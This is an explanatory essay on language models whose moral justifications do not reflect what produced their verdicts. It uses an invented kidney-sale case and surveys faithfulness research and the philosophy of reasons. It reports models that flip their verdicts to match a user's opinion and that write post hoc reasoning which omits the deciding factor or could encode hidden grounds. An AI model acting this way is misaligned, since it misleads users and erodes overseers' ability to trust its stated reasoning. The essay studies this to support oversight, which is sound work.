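# Whether an unfaithful moral justification can still be a sound argument

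## The question and an example

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give a verdict and reasons when asked whether an act is wrong. Tests have shown that the reasons sometimes leave out whatever settled the verdict, such as a hint in the question about which answer the user hoped for. The argument may still be good, even though it gives a false account of how the model reached its verdict. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much the false account should count against the argument.

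The same problem arises with people. A politician can give excellent reasons for a policy but support it only to please a donor, and philosophers were writing about reasons, causes and trust in speakers long before chatbots existed. With a language model, a researcher can ask the same question hundreds of times, change a single detail, and see whether its verdict changes. Nobody can do that with a politician, so a mismatch between stated reasons and real causes is much easier to demonstrate in a model.

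### Selling a kidney

The following case is invented. A user tells a model that people should, in the user's opinion, be free to sell a kidney, and asks whether doing so is morally permissible. The model answers yes and argues:

1. Adults may accept bodily risk for pay, up to the level of risk in jobs that society allows, unless some other moral difference tells against it.
2. Selling a kidney is no riskier than such jobs.
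3. There is no other moral difference between selling a kidney and doing such a job.

Therefore, selling a kidney is permissible.

Another user asks the same question but expresses the opposite opinion. This time the model answers no, on the grounds that buyers would exploit the sellers' poverty, which amounts to denying premise 3. Suppose a researcher repeats both versions many times, and the verdict follows the user's opinion every time, but the reasons given never mention that opinion.

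Real models behave somewhat like this, though less neatly. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added short cues to moral dilemmas, such as a sentence in which the user states a personal preference. The cues shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models tended to soften or withhold negative judgments when replying to the user, compared with their independent evaluations of the same conduct. Models don't usually reverse their positions completely, however. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models on 78 dilemmas with a seven-point answer scale and found that models shifted readily toward positions near their own and much less toward distant ones. The kidney example exaggerates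 for clarity, but a model that changed its verdict in one conversation out of six would raise the same question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sale of Human Organs* sets out a version of this argument under the name "the argument from consistency". The philosopher Julian Savulescu compares the kidney seller to a deep-sea diver who takes a more dangerous job for an extra $30,000 because he likes expensive holidays. Savulescu asks why the seller may not sell a kidney if the diver may take the job. Cécile Fabre makes the same point with full-time boxers and building workers.

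Premise 2 is the easiest to check against data, at least in part. The encyclopedia reports that the British transplant service puts the donor's risk of dying after the operation at about one in 3,000. A newer review, *Evaluating Risk in Kidney Living Donors* (Ortiz, Marson and colleagues, 2025), cites a lower figure from an analysis of 164,593 donations, with fewer than one death per 10,000 within 90 days, and notes that such deaths have become much rarer over the past decade. The review also cites an American study which estimated that 30.8 of every 10,000 donors would develop kidney failure within 15 years, compared with 3.9 of every 10,000 similarly healthy people who kept both kidneys. Data beyond 15 or 20 years are scarce, which matters most for young donors.

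These figures have to be compared with the danger of the jobs. That requires choosing a unit of risk, because an operation carries most of its risk once, while a diver takes a new risk every working year. In a chapter on kidney sales and dangerous employment, James Stacey Taylor complains that people who use the analogy often don't check that it is close, and he compares the dangers statistically rather than relying on intuition. Erik Malmqvist doubts that the risks are comparable at all once one counts everything.

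Premise 3 is harder to defend because it denies that there is a moral difference between selling a kidney and doing a dangerous job. Critics of organ markets have proposed several differences: payment would crowd out free donation, it would undermine the seller's consent, and buyers would exploit the poor. Simon Rippon adds that having the option to sell can itself harm poor people, since creditors and relatives may then expect them to use it. *Organ Markets, Options, and an Over-Inclusiveness Objection* (2024) replies that Rippon's reasoning proves too much, since it would imply that the United States does an unemployed Mexican a favour by barring him from dangerous farm work in California. If that reply succeeds, Rippon's objection to premise 3 fails, but the other proposed differences still need answers.

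### A report and an argument

A reader who sees the three premises in a chatbot's reply will naturally take them as an explanation of why the model reached its conclusion. That explanation combines a report about the model, that the premises produced its conclusion, with an argument that they support it.

Testing the report takes different evidence from testing the argument. To test the report, a researcher changes the input and watches the output. In the example, the researcher changed only the user's opinion, not the facts about kidneys, and the verdict flipped. The report is therefore false, because it omits the factor that decided which way the verdict went. The premises may still have played some part, since perhaps the model would not have agreed with the user without a presentable argument. To test the argument, a researcher looks at surgical records, accident statistics and the literature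 on exploitation, none of which includes the user's opinion. The argument can therefore be good even though the report is false.

A model can also report its reasoning accurately and still give an unsound argument. For example, it might actually reach its verdict through premise 2, regardless of what the user thinks, but rely on a death rate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Computer scientists call a justification *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the verdict, and unfaithful if it does not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) traces this usage to a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. It separates faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss what influenced the output. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a model that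 produces a sensible rationale has earned credit for generating a rationale, which can be useful in itself, but not yet for identifying the source of a decision.

Nobody can directly observe what produced a model's verdict, so researchers need indirect tests of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes counting an explanation as faithful if reading it helps people better predict the model's answers to similar questions. The kidney justification fails this test. Nothing in its three premises depends on who is asking, so someone who had read them would expect the model to give the same verdict to a user who disapproves of kidney sales, and would be wrong every time.

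An ordinary reader cannot check the report by rerunning the conversation a few hundred times, so they have only the model's word for it. Philosophers call a statement that the listener is asked to believe on the speaker's word *testimony*. An argument is supposed to give the reader something to check, but in practice it often contains testimony too. Most people who ask about selling a kidney do not know the mortality figures, so if they accept premise 2 without looking them up, they are taking the model's word for that as well.

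### Valid, sound and true

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the standard definitions of both terms. An argument is *valid* if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion is false. It is *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true. Neither definition refers to who makes the argument or how they came up with it.

The kidney argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its three premises are. Under premise 1, a paid risk is permissible if it does not exceed the risk of jobs society allows and no other moral difference counts against it. Premise 2 states that selling a kidney meets the first condition, and premise 3 states that it meets the second. The "unless" clause in premise 1 makes that premise easy to accept, but it also means that the argument is valid only with premise 3, which has to rule out every other moral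 difference.

Whether the argument is sound depends on whether its premises are true, which people who have studied organ markets for decades still dispute. But at most one of the two arguments the model gave its two users can be sound, because a sound argument always has a true conclusion, and selling a kidney cannot be both permissible and impermissible under the same conditions. The flip does not show which one is sound, or whether either is.

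A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose that selling a kidney is permissible, and consider this argument: whatever the user approves of is permissible; the user approves of selling kidneys; therefore selling kidneys is permissible. The argument is valid and its conclusion is, by supposition, true, but it is worthless because its first premise is absurd. The model would have had to give roughly this argument to be faithful. Showing that the premise is absurd would not show that selling a kidney is wrong.

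*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 33 asked for justifications. Comparing verdicts with a reference answer can show that a model tends to reach the expected conclusion. But such a test would pass the absurd argument about the user's approval as readily as a sound one if its conclusion matched the reference answer.

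A sound argument must have true premises, but some philosophers deny that moral claims can be true, or true independently of what people value. They can still call a moral argument sound if they require its moral premises to survive scrutiny instead of being true. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, quotes Sharon Street's version of this standard, which counts moral judgments as correct if they "withstand some (specified) procedure of scrutiny" from the standpoint of further judgments. Premise 1 would then be correct for a person whose other convictions support it, such as someone who on reflection sees nothing wrong in paying divers extra for danger. Greif objects that this makes moral truth relative to the individual. If it does, the kidney argument could be sound for one reader and unsound for another.

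Other philosophers hold that moral statements express attitudes and describe nothing. *The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* (2014) shows how arguments made of such statements might be valid. Two attitudes are inconsistent if no possible world could fulfil both, as when someone opposes all cruel practices but favours one that is cruel. An argument is "attitudinally valid" for a person if they cannot accept its premises and reject its conclusion without having inconsistent attitudes. Attitudes gain support by fitting well with one another and with the person's factual beliefs.

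None of this affects premise 2, which is an ordinary factual claim whatever one thinks about morality. The substitute has some appeal even for people who believe in moral truths. Snoswell and colleagues point out that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions. They recommend assessing whether a model's judgments are reasonable and consistent rather than whether they match one official answer.

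### Two views of the flipped verdict

Almost everyone in the debate can agree that the kidney argument might be sound even though the report that comes with it is false. They disagree about what a reader should do after learning that the report is false.

On the merits view, the reader should judge the stated reasons by their quality alone. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, then selling a kidney is permissible, and a reader who dismisses the argument because the model was flattering someone wrongly rejects a true conclusion. If a premise is false, a faithful report would not make it true. In both cases, the reader needs to check the premises. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, defend a close relative of this view. They argue that considerations that count in favour of a decision are enough to justify it, whether or not they moved anyone, and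 that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain how it works. But a model that changes its verdict to suit each user would hardly be reliable, so their position supports considering the kidney argument more than it supports trusting the model that gave it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) applies something like the merits view by testing whether models' reasoning and justifications hold up under challenge.

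On the trust view, readers have good reason to rely less on the stated reasons in an unfaithful justification, because they seldom check everything and trust the speaker for the rest. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a worry that Haas and colleagues raised earlier in 2026: a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Haas's co-author Josh May is a philosopher, the group argues that moral competence, the capacity to give acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons, is probably the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well at scale.

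In the kidney case, the trust view applies most strongly to premise 3. A reader can look up a death rate, but it is much harder to confirm that no other moral difference exists, and most people will assume that a well-informed speaker would have mentioned one. The model told the user who approved that there was no other difference, but it mentioned exploitation to the user who already disapproved.

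## Evidence that models' stated moral reasons did not produce their verdicts

In the kidney example, the researcher knew what had changed the verdict because they had planted it. Many real tests of faithfulness work the same way. Others alter the model's written reasoning or look inside the model for an answer it has already reached. Researchers developed most of these methods on factual and logical questions, where a wrong answer is easy to spot, and usually apply them to a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer.

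### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman introduced the best-known version of the hint test in 2023. Turpin's summary, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, describes the design. The researchers give a model some worked multiple-choice questions and then a new one. In the biased version, they reorder the options in the worked questions so that the correct answer is always (A). If the model then picks (A) on new questions where (A) is wrong, the pattern has influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions this.

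The models' reasoning did not mention the biases that influenced their answers. Such biases cut accuracy by as much as 36 percent, averaged over 13 tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options, for instance by exploiting an ambiguity in the question. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the bias worse. Turpin also noticed that many of the arguments were normal until near the end, where a caveat or mistake tipped them toward the biased answer. Nothing in training specifically rewarded the models for reporting their reasons accurately, but Turpin and his co-authors still found the degree of unfaithfulness somewhat surprising.

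If adding a hint changes a model's answer and its stated reasoning never mentions the hint, then the reasoning omits something that affected the answer. Passing this test proves much less. Turpin calls it a "necessary, but not sufficient" test, because a model that ignores the hint may still be influenced by something nobody thought to plant.

Failing the test doesn't show that the stated reasons had no effect on the verdict, either. Turpin distinguishes the reasoning that leads to an answer from whatever led the model to write that reasoning, and readers see only the reasoning. In the kidney case, the user's approval may have led the model to write that there is no other moral difference, and that sentence may then have led it to answer "permissible". If so, the premises affected the verdict, but they don't explain why the model wrote them instead of the argument about exploitation.

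Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object on similar grounds that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced a large network. They first reproduced the earlier result with three small models. When a hint had changed the answer, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought failed to mention it. They then sampled each question 128 times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had nearly a 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the others stayed below 50 percent. More attempts hardly raised the chance for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

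So incompleteness may explain some of the omissions, at least for hints that a model can politely acknowledge. But this doesn't help a reader much, because they normally get one reply rather than sixteen. Omitting a hint that decides the answer is also more serious than omitting one influence among hundreds.

### Reversing the question

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might be more candid when nobody is trying to mislead it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) therefore used no hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked 15 models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", and collected ten responses to each. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, contradicts itself. The 4,834 pairs of questions covered topics such as the release dates of films and the locations of rivers.

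One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said that the river is not south of the salt flat, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example Arcuschin and colleagues print, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Someone who saw only one of these answers might not notice a problem.

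A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and its errors matched a general lean toward yes or no on similar questions. By this standard, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13 percent of pairs and DeepSeek R1 on 0.37 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length before answering, was unfaithful on two pairs, or 0.04 percent.

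These rates are lower than Zaman and Srivastava's 80 percent, but they aren't directly comparable because they are fractions of different things. Zaman and Srivastava counted only cases in which a hint had switched the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the many on which no bias was strong enough to affect the answer. A model could score 0.04 percent on the reversed questions and still usually fail to mention a bias when one changed its answer.

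Some of the contradictions may also be errors of recall. Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and a model that reasons from a different release date is mistaken but not unfaithful. Among models with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, a median of 52 percent of those pairs involved altered facts without a switch of argument. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect motivated selection even in these pairs, because the alterations consistently favoured the same answer. A further 18 percent involved a switch of argument with the same facts, which differences in recall cannot explain.

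These models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for late-2026 models. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but some newer models were less faithful than their predecessors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also became slightly less faithful with a larger reasoning budget, partly because it made up reasons to answer questions that it had previously declined for lack of information.

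Arcuschin and colleagues warn that unfaithfulness is harder to detect where several answers are defensible. Moral questions are an example. A researcher could ask a model whether selling a kidney is permissible and, separately, whether it is wrong, and find that it says yes to both. When a model contradicts itself about a river, a map shows which answer is false, but there is no comparable way to tell which moral answer the model distorted its reasoning to reach.

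### Cutting the reasoning short

Another test keeps the question the same and alters the chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer after two sentences is the same as the answer after ten, the last eight probably made no difference. They call such reasoning *post hoc*, meaning that the model produced it after the conclusion was already settled. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Models relied heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and made no use of it for others.

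Cutting the text shows whether it contributes to the answer, which a hint test cannot do, but not whether it is a false report. For example, a person can see at once that a cruel prank was wrong and then correctly explain what made them think so. Lanham and colleagues accept that post hoc reasoning can be faithful in this way. But *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful reasoning, lists post hoc reasoning as one of the two main sources of unfaithfulness, and its definition of the term requires that the steps do not reflect the real decision process. Two researchers using these different definitions could therefore agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it was faithful.

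Tests that insert mistakes into a model's reasoning can also count a truthful answer as unfaithful. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, imagines an experimenter who takes control of someone's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets them finish a sentence about which language Parisians speak. If they say "French", they are telling the truth, but the experiment scores them as unfaithful. Larger models tended to score worse on Lanham's tests, and Lanham's team suspected that this was because they already knew more of the answers. The scores also followed a pattern that would be strange if they measured candour. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which re-examines the measure, notes that a model with 13 billion parameters had scored as more faithful than both much smaller and much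 larger models.

### Finding the answer before the reasoning

As a model processes a question, it computes millions of internal numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the model's eventual answer from those numbers before the model has written any reasoning. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers alter the activations and see whether the output changes, a method called *steering*.

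*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested models from three families. The models registered whether each option was correct as soon as they had read it. When the researchers steered a model toward another option, it made up a chain of thought to support that option.

This is the most direct evidence that an answer fixed in advance can produce the argument for it. But steering might change the model's beliefs about the subject as well as which option it favours, in which case the new argument could accurately report those changed beliefs. The study also found that post hoc reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics. A yes-or-no moral question seems more like a multiple-choice item than a long calculation, so I expect a good deal of post hoc reasoning there, though only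 by analogy.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, used probes to look for ethical theories, rather than verdicts, in models' moral reasoning. The models reasoned about moral scenarios in four steps, and the dominant theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 percent of the time, for example from duties to consequences. A model that switches theories may be looking for support for a verdict it has already reached, or it may be considering the case from several sides, as one of the four instructions told it to. Huang and colleagues say they cannot tell which from observation alone.

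### What counts as faithful

These disputes reflect a disagreement about what faithfulness requires. According to nostalgebraist, much of the research tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning alone, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reasoning to be an honest account. It isn't necessary because a single earlier process might produce both the text and the answer, and the text could accurately describe that process even if deleting the text didn't change the answer. Dependence isn't sufficient either, since the text might influence the answer through something other than its plain meaning. For example, a model could openly argue for an answer on one ground while encoding a different ground in the same text.

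The kidney example is a more ordinary case of insufficiency, if the user's opinion determined which premises the model wrote. Turpin's experiment may fit this pattern too, since the reasoning changed along with the answer. Nostalgebraist originally described that experiment as holding the reasoning roughly constant, but later withdrew the description while keeping the essay's overall conclusions.

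*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, and it challenges the assumption that they can be used this way. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the tests behind this scepticism give conflicting results. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with an ellipsis. In many setups this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, and in one it changed 60 percent. The written reasons had therefore contributed to those answers even though they did not mention the hint.

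A justification that omits the deciding factor is still an inaccurate account of how the model reached its verdict, but this result is evidence against the stronger claim that stated reasons have no effect on verdicts.

### Studies of moral verdicts

Research has found several problems with how models answer moral questions, and not all of them are unfaithfulness. A model may judge the same case differently when someone rewords it, or it may reach the usual human verdict on unusual grounds. In either case, its stated reasons could still have produced its verdict, and showing that they did not is harder than showing either problem.

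The largest of these studies, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), is mainly about inconsistency. Four models assigned blame in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is no more than chance would explain, since verdicts changed in 4 to 13 percent of cases even when the text stayed the same. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent. On a smaller sample, 22.8 percent changed when the models were asked for the explanation before the verdict.

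One case closely resembles the kidney example. A man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. The researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with the sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained that he was "overstepping boundaries", but that reason applied equally to the original story.

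Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the explanations are rationalizations of the verdicts. Their main evidence is that the explanations changed in tone and vocabulary when the presentation changed, but faithful explanations would also change if the model judged the two versions differently. They concede that a change in point of view can subtly alter morally relevant features, such as who seems to have acted intentionally. The tea case is stronger evidence than the averages because the verdict changed even though the stated reason was available throughout.

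In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had human annotators and models judge 500 short scenarios and, for many of them, choose their grounds from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time, but often on different grounds. In one scenario, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses, giving the excuse that the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong.

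On a scale from 0 to 1, the moral principles that models and people selected for such excuses overlapped by 0.235, which is not much lower than the 0.265 overlap among the annotators' own selections. A model that objects to the theft may also have rejected the excuse for that reason. Machidon and colleagues say that their comparison is not evidence about what caused the models' verdicts.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested whether models' justifications match their choices. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had other models grade the responses on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from fear of punishment up to universal ethical principles. Of more than 600 responses, 86 percent were graded in the top two stages, where Kasat and colleagues place about 20 percent of people. Justifications and choices mostly went together,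 with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, paired high-stage justifications with choices the researchers considered more typical of lower stages, a pattern they call "moral decoupling".

If a model's stated reasons supported one act but it chose another, that would be good evidence that those reasons did not produce the choice. A mismatch between Kohlberg stages is weaker evidence, because the stages classify reasons, and people at different stages can make the same choice. Kasat and colleagues themselves say that establishing that the moral language is hollow would require evidence from inside the models.

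Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, came closer to testing whether stated reasons produce verdicts by changing when models gave their reasons. They used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Models either reasoned before deciding or explained their decision afterwards. Another model sorted the reasons into those about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, and those about duties and rules, such as treating everyone equally. Reasons about outcomes made up about 53 percent when the reasoning came before the decision and 62 percent when it came after.

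An explanation written after the verdict cannot have caused it, though it might still describe the cause correctly. The shift toward outcomes makes that doubtful, because models that decided first saved the larger of two unequal groups less often, 64 percent of the time compared with 79 percent when they reasoned first. But the two sets of reasons therefore accompany different decisions, so some of the difference between them may be legitimate. Samway and colleagues think that reasoning before the verdict is more faithful, because it more closely tracks how often a model saves the larger group, but they acknowledge that they cannot establish causality.

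The evidence for causal unfaithfulness is therefore stronger for factual questions than for moral ones. Blandfort and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to moral dilemmas and showed that such remarks can change a model's choice. To show that the justification is also unfaithful, a researcher has to check that it doesn't mention the remark.

### What written reasoning still reveals

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to someone studying a model. The evaluation organisation METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), asked whether chains of thought, even if incomplete, contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggested that they might. One reason to expect this is that a model working on a hard problem has to carry intermediate results forward, and nostalgebraist points out that it does so in the written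 text. On an easy question, the model doesn't need to use the text this way.

Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using chains of thought to discount bad outputs rather than to certify good ones. In one of their examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the correct answer to a hard mathematics problem by testing a single case, then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints". A reader can see from the text that the proof is missing. If the model had left out something that influenced its answer, as it did in the kidney case, a reader could not have detected the omission from the text.

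## Reasons that justify and reasons that cause

The word "reason" can mean either what supports a conclusion or what led someone to it, so it is easy to mistake a discovery about the model for a discovery about kidneys. Philosophers distinguish these two meanings for both actions and beliefs.

### Normative and motivating reasons

A *normative reason* is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" doing something, whether or not it moves anyone. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone in fact acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor (the British finance minister) who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If she introduces it for that reason, it is also her motivating reason. But a corrupt Chancellor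 might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. That is not a normative reason for the tax, though the tax would still reduce obesity just as much.

Jonathan Dancy holds that the labels "normative" and "motivating" mark two questions we can ask about a consideration, whether it favours the act and whether it moved the person. Scanlon and Derek Parfit think that nobody can explain "counting in favour" in simpler terms. Others try, for instance by saying that a reason helps explain how an act would achieve something the person desires. Parfit and others also allow for merely apparent reasons, which are beliefs that might make it reasonable to act even if they are false. If the death rate in premise 2 of the kidney argument is wrong, someone who trusts it has only an apparent reason to accept the conclusion. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu's view of justified decisions relies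 on the distinction between normative and motivating reasons.

Some facts explain what a person does without being reasons of either sort. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. The consideration that moves him is her infidelity, which is imaginary. The fact that he believes in it explains the killing, but he never weighs that fact. Similarly, the user's opinion may explain the model's verdict on kidneys without being a consideration.

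### Davidson's missing "because"

In the early 1960s many philosophers were convinced that causation had no part in making one consideration, out of all those a person has in mind, the one they acted on. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" names a cause of Gilbert's kneeling. Donald Davidson did most to overturn that consensus, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

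According to Davidson, a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude toward acts of some kind and believes that this act is of that kind. For example, someone who flips a switch wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. The attitude and the belief show what could be said for the act from the person's point of view, but they don't yet explain it, because a person can have a reason for an act, and perform the act, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it".

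The encyclopedia's example is someone who hoovers early in the morning. They won't have time later, and the noise will also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. They might recognise both as reasons but act on only one. Their beliefs, attitudes and action are the same whichever reason they act on. Davidson proposes that the difference is causal. One attitude and belief caused the hoovering, while the others were present but did not cause it.

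The main alternative came from philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. They held that giving a reason explains an act by redescribing it as part of a familiar pattern of rules and expectations. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm. Once we learn that he is signalling, we understand the movement, but we seem to have learned nothing about its causes.

Davidson agrees that reasons redescribe acts, but he thinks this does not solve the original problem. A driver approaching a turn may know that he ought to signal, know how, and raise his arm, yet only be waving to a friend. The pattern shows that he had a reason to raise his arm, not that he raised it for that reason. Redescription can also work through causes, as when we describe an injury as a burn. Another objection to treating reasons as causes was that causes require laws, whereas we often know why someone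 acted without knowing any law. Davidson replies that an explanation can cite a cause without citing a law.

This leaves Davidson's positive case thinner than its influence might suggest. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, identify his main argument as the lack of any real alternative, so the argument fails if someone finds one. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Reasons for Action* (2011), complains that his answer has caused confusion and offers a different, "minimal and formal" account of how a person's own reasons explain what they do. Most philosophers have also given up Davidson's view that motivating reasons are mental states. Othello, for example, thinks about what Desdemona did, not about his own beliefs. However, someone can accept this and keep the causal link by saying that Othello's reason is what he thought, and that his thinking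 it caused him to act.

But causing an act isn't enough to make something the reason for it. Suppose a waiter wants to humiliate a rude customer and realises that spilling soup on him would do it. The thought unnerves the waiter so much that his hands shake and the soup spills. His desire and belief caused the spill, but he didn't spill the soup for that reason; it was an accident. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. They usually add that reasons must cause acts "in the right way", but disagree about which way that is. In 1963 Davidson hoped someone would supply a full set of conditions, but by the time he collected his essays, he had concluded that this was too optimistic.

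As nostalgebraist suggested, a model's chain of thought might affect the answer through something other than its plain meaning. If it does, the written reasons are causes only in the way the waiter's thought was.

### Having support and using it

Davidson's point also applies to belief. In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter describe a woman called Sam who believes it will rain today. She has seen a reliable forecast that gives a 95 percent chance of rain, but she doesn't trust forecasts and just woke up feeling sure. In another version, she trusts the forecast and believes it will rain because of it.

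In both versions, Sam has good support available for the proposition that it will rain. Philosophers call this *propositional justification*. She holds her belief because of that support only in the version where she trusts the forecast, and then she also has *doxastic justification*, from the Greek word for belief. The relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it is the *basing relation*, and those reasons can be bad. If Sam expects rain because her horoscope predicted it, her belief is based on a reason that doesn't justify it.

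The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* sets out the main theories of what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. On a causal theory, the reason has to produce or sustain the belief. On a doxastic theory, the person has to consider the reason a good one. Both give the right answers about Sam, but both have trouble with other cases. In a case that troubles causal theories, Alvin Plantinga imagines that he suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled and spills hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence that his leg hurts. In the encyclopedia's counterexample to doxastic theories, Ezekiel's cult leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but accepting it doesn't mean that all his other beliefs are based on his belief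 in God.

Causal theorists have tried to exclude cases like Plantinga's spilled tea, in which one belief causes another without being the reason the person holds it. Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person thinks the reason supports it. John Turri requires that the reason cause the belief through a cognitive habit, such as a pattern of inference. Plantinga's case meets neither condition.

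Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists two further accounts. On the first, a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief on losing that reason. On the second, a belief is based on the reasons the person would give in its defence if asked. Under the second account, a language model that would cite the three kidney premises when questioned would count as basing its verdict on them, whatever the result of a hint test. We therefore could not use that account to tell a faithful justification from an unfaithful one.

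### The lawyer and the cards

In 1971 Keith Lehrer published an example that philosophers still argue about. All the evidence suggests that a man has committed seven gruesome murders, and everyone believes that he also committed an eighth. His lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows his client is innocent of it, and he recognises that it shows this. But like everyone else, he badly wants to believe that the police have found the killer of all eight victims. The reasoning alone could not overcome that wish, so he remains convinced only because of his faith in the cards.

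Lehrer thinks the reasoning gives the lawyer knowledge, because the lawyer understands the proof and so has good reasons for his belief. Yet the proof neither produced the belief nor sustains it. If Lehrer is right, and a belief must be based on good reasons to count as knowledge, then a belief can be based on reasons that do not cause it, and causal theories of basing are false.

Alvin Goldman finds the example unconvincing. When he clearly imagines a lawyer who believes his client is innocent solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to him to say that the lawyer knows this, or even that his belief is justified. To a causal theorist, the lawyer resembles Sam when she ignores the forecast, because he has excellent support for his belief but isn't using it.

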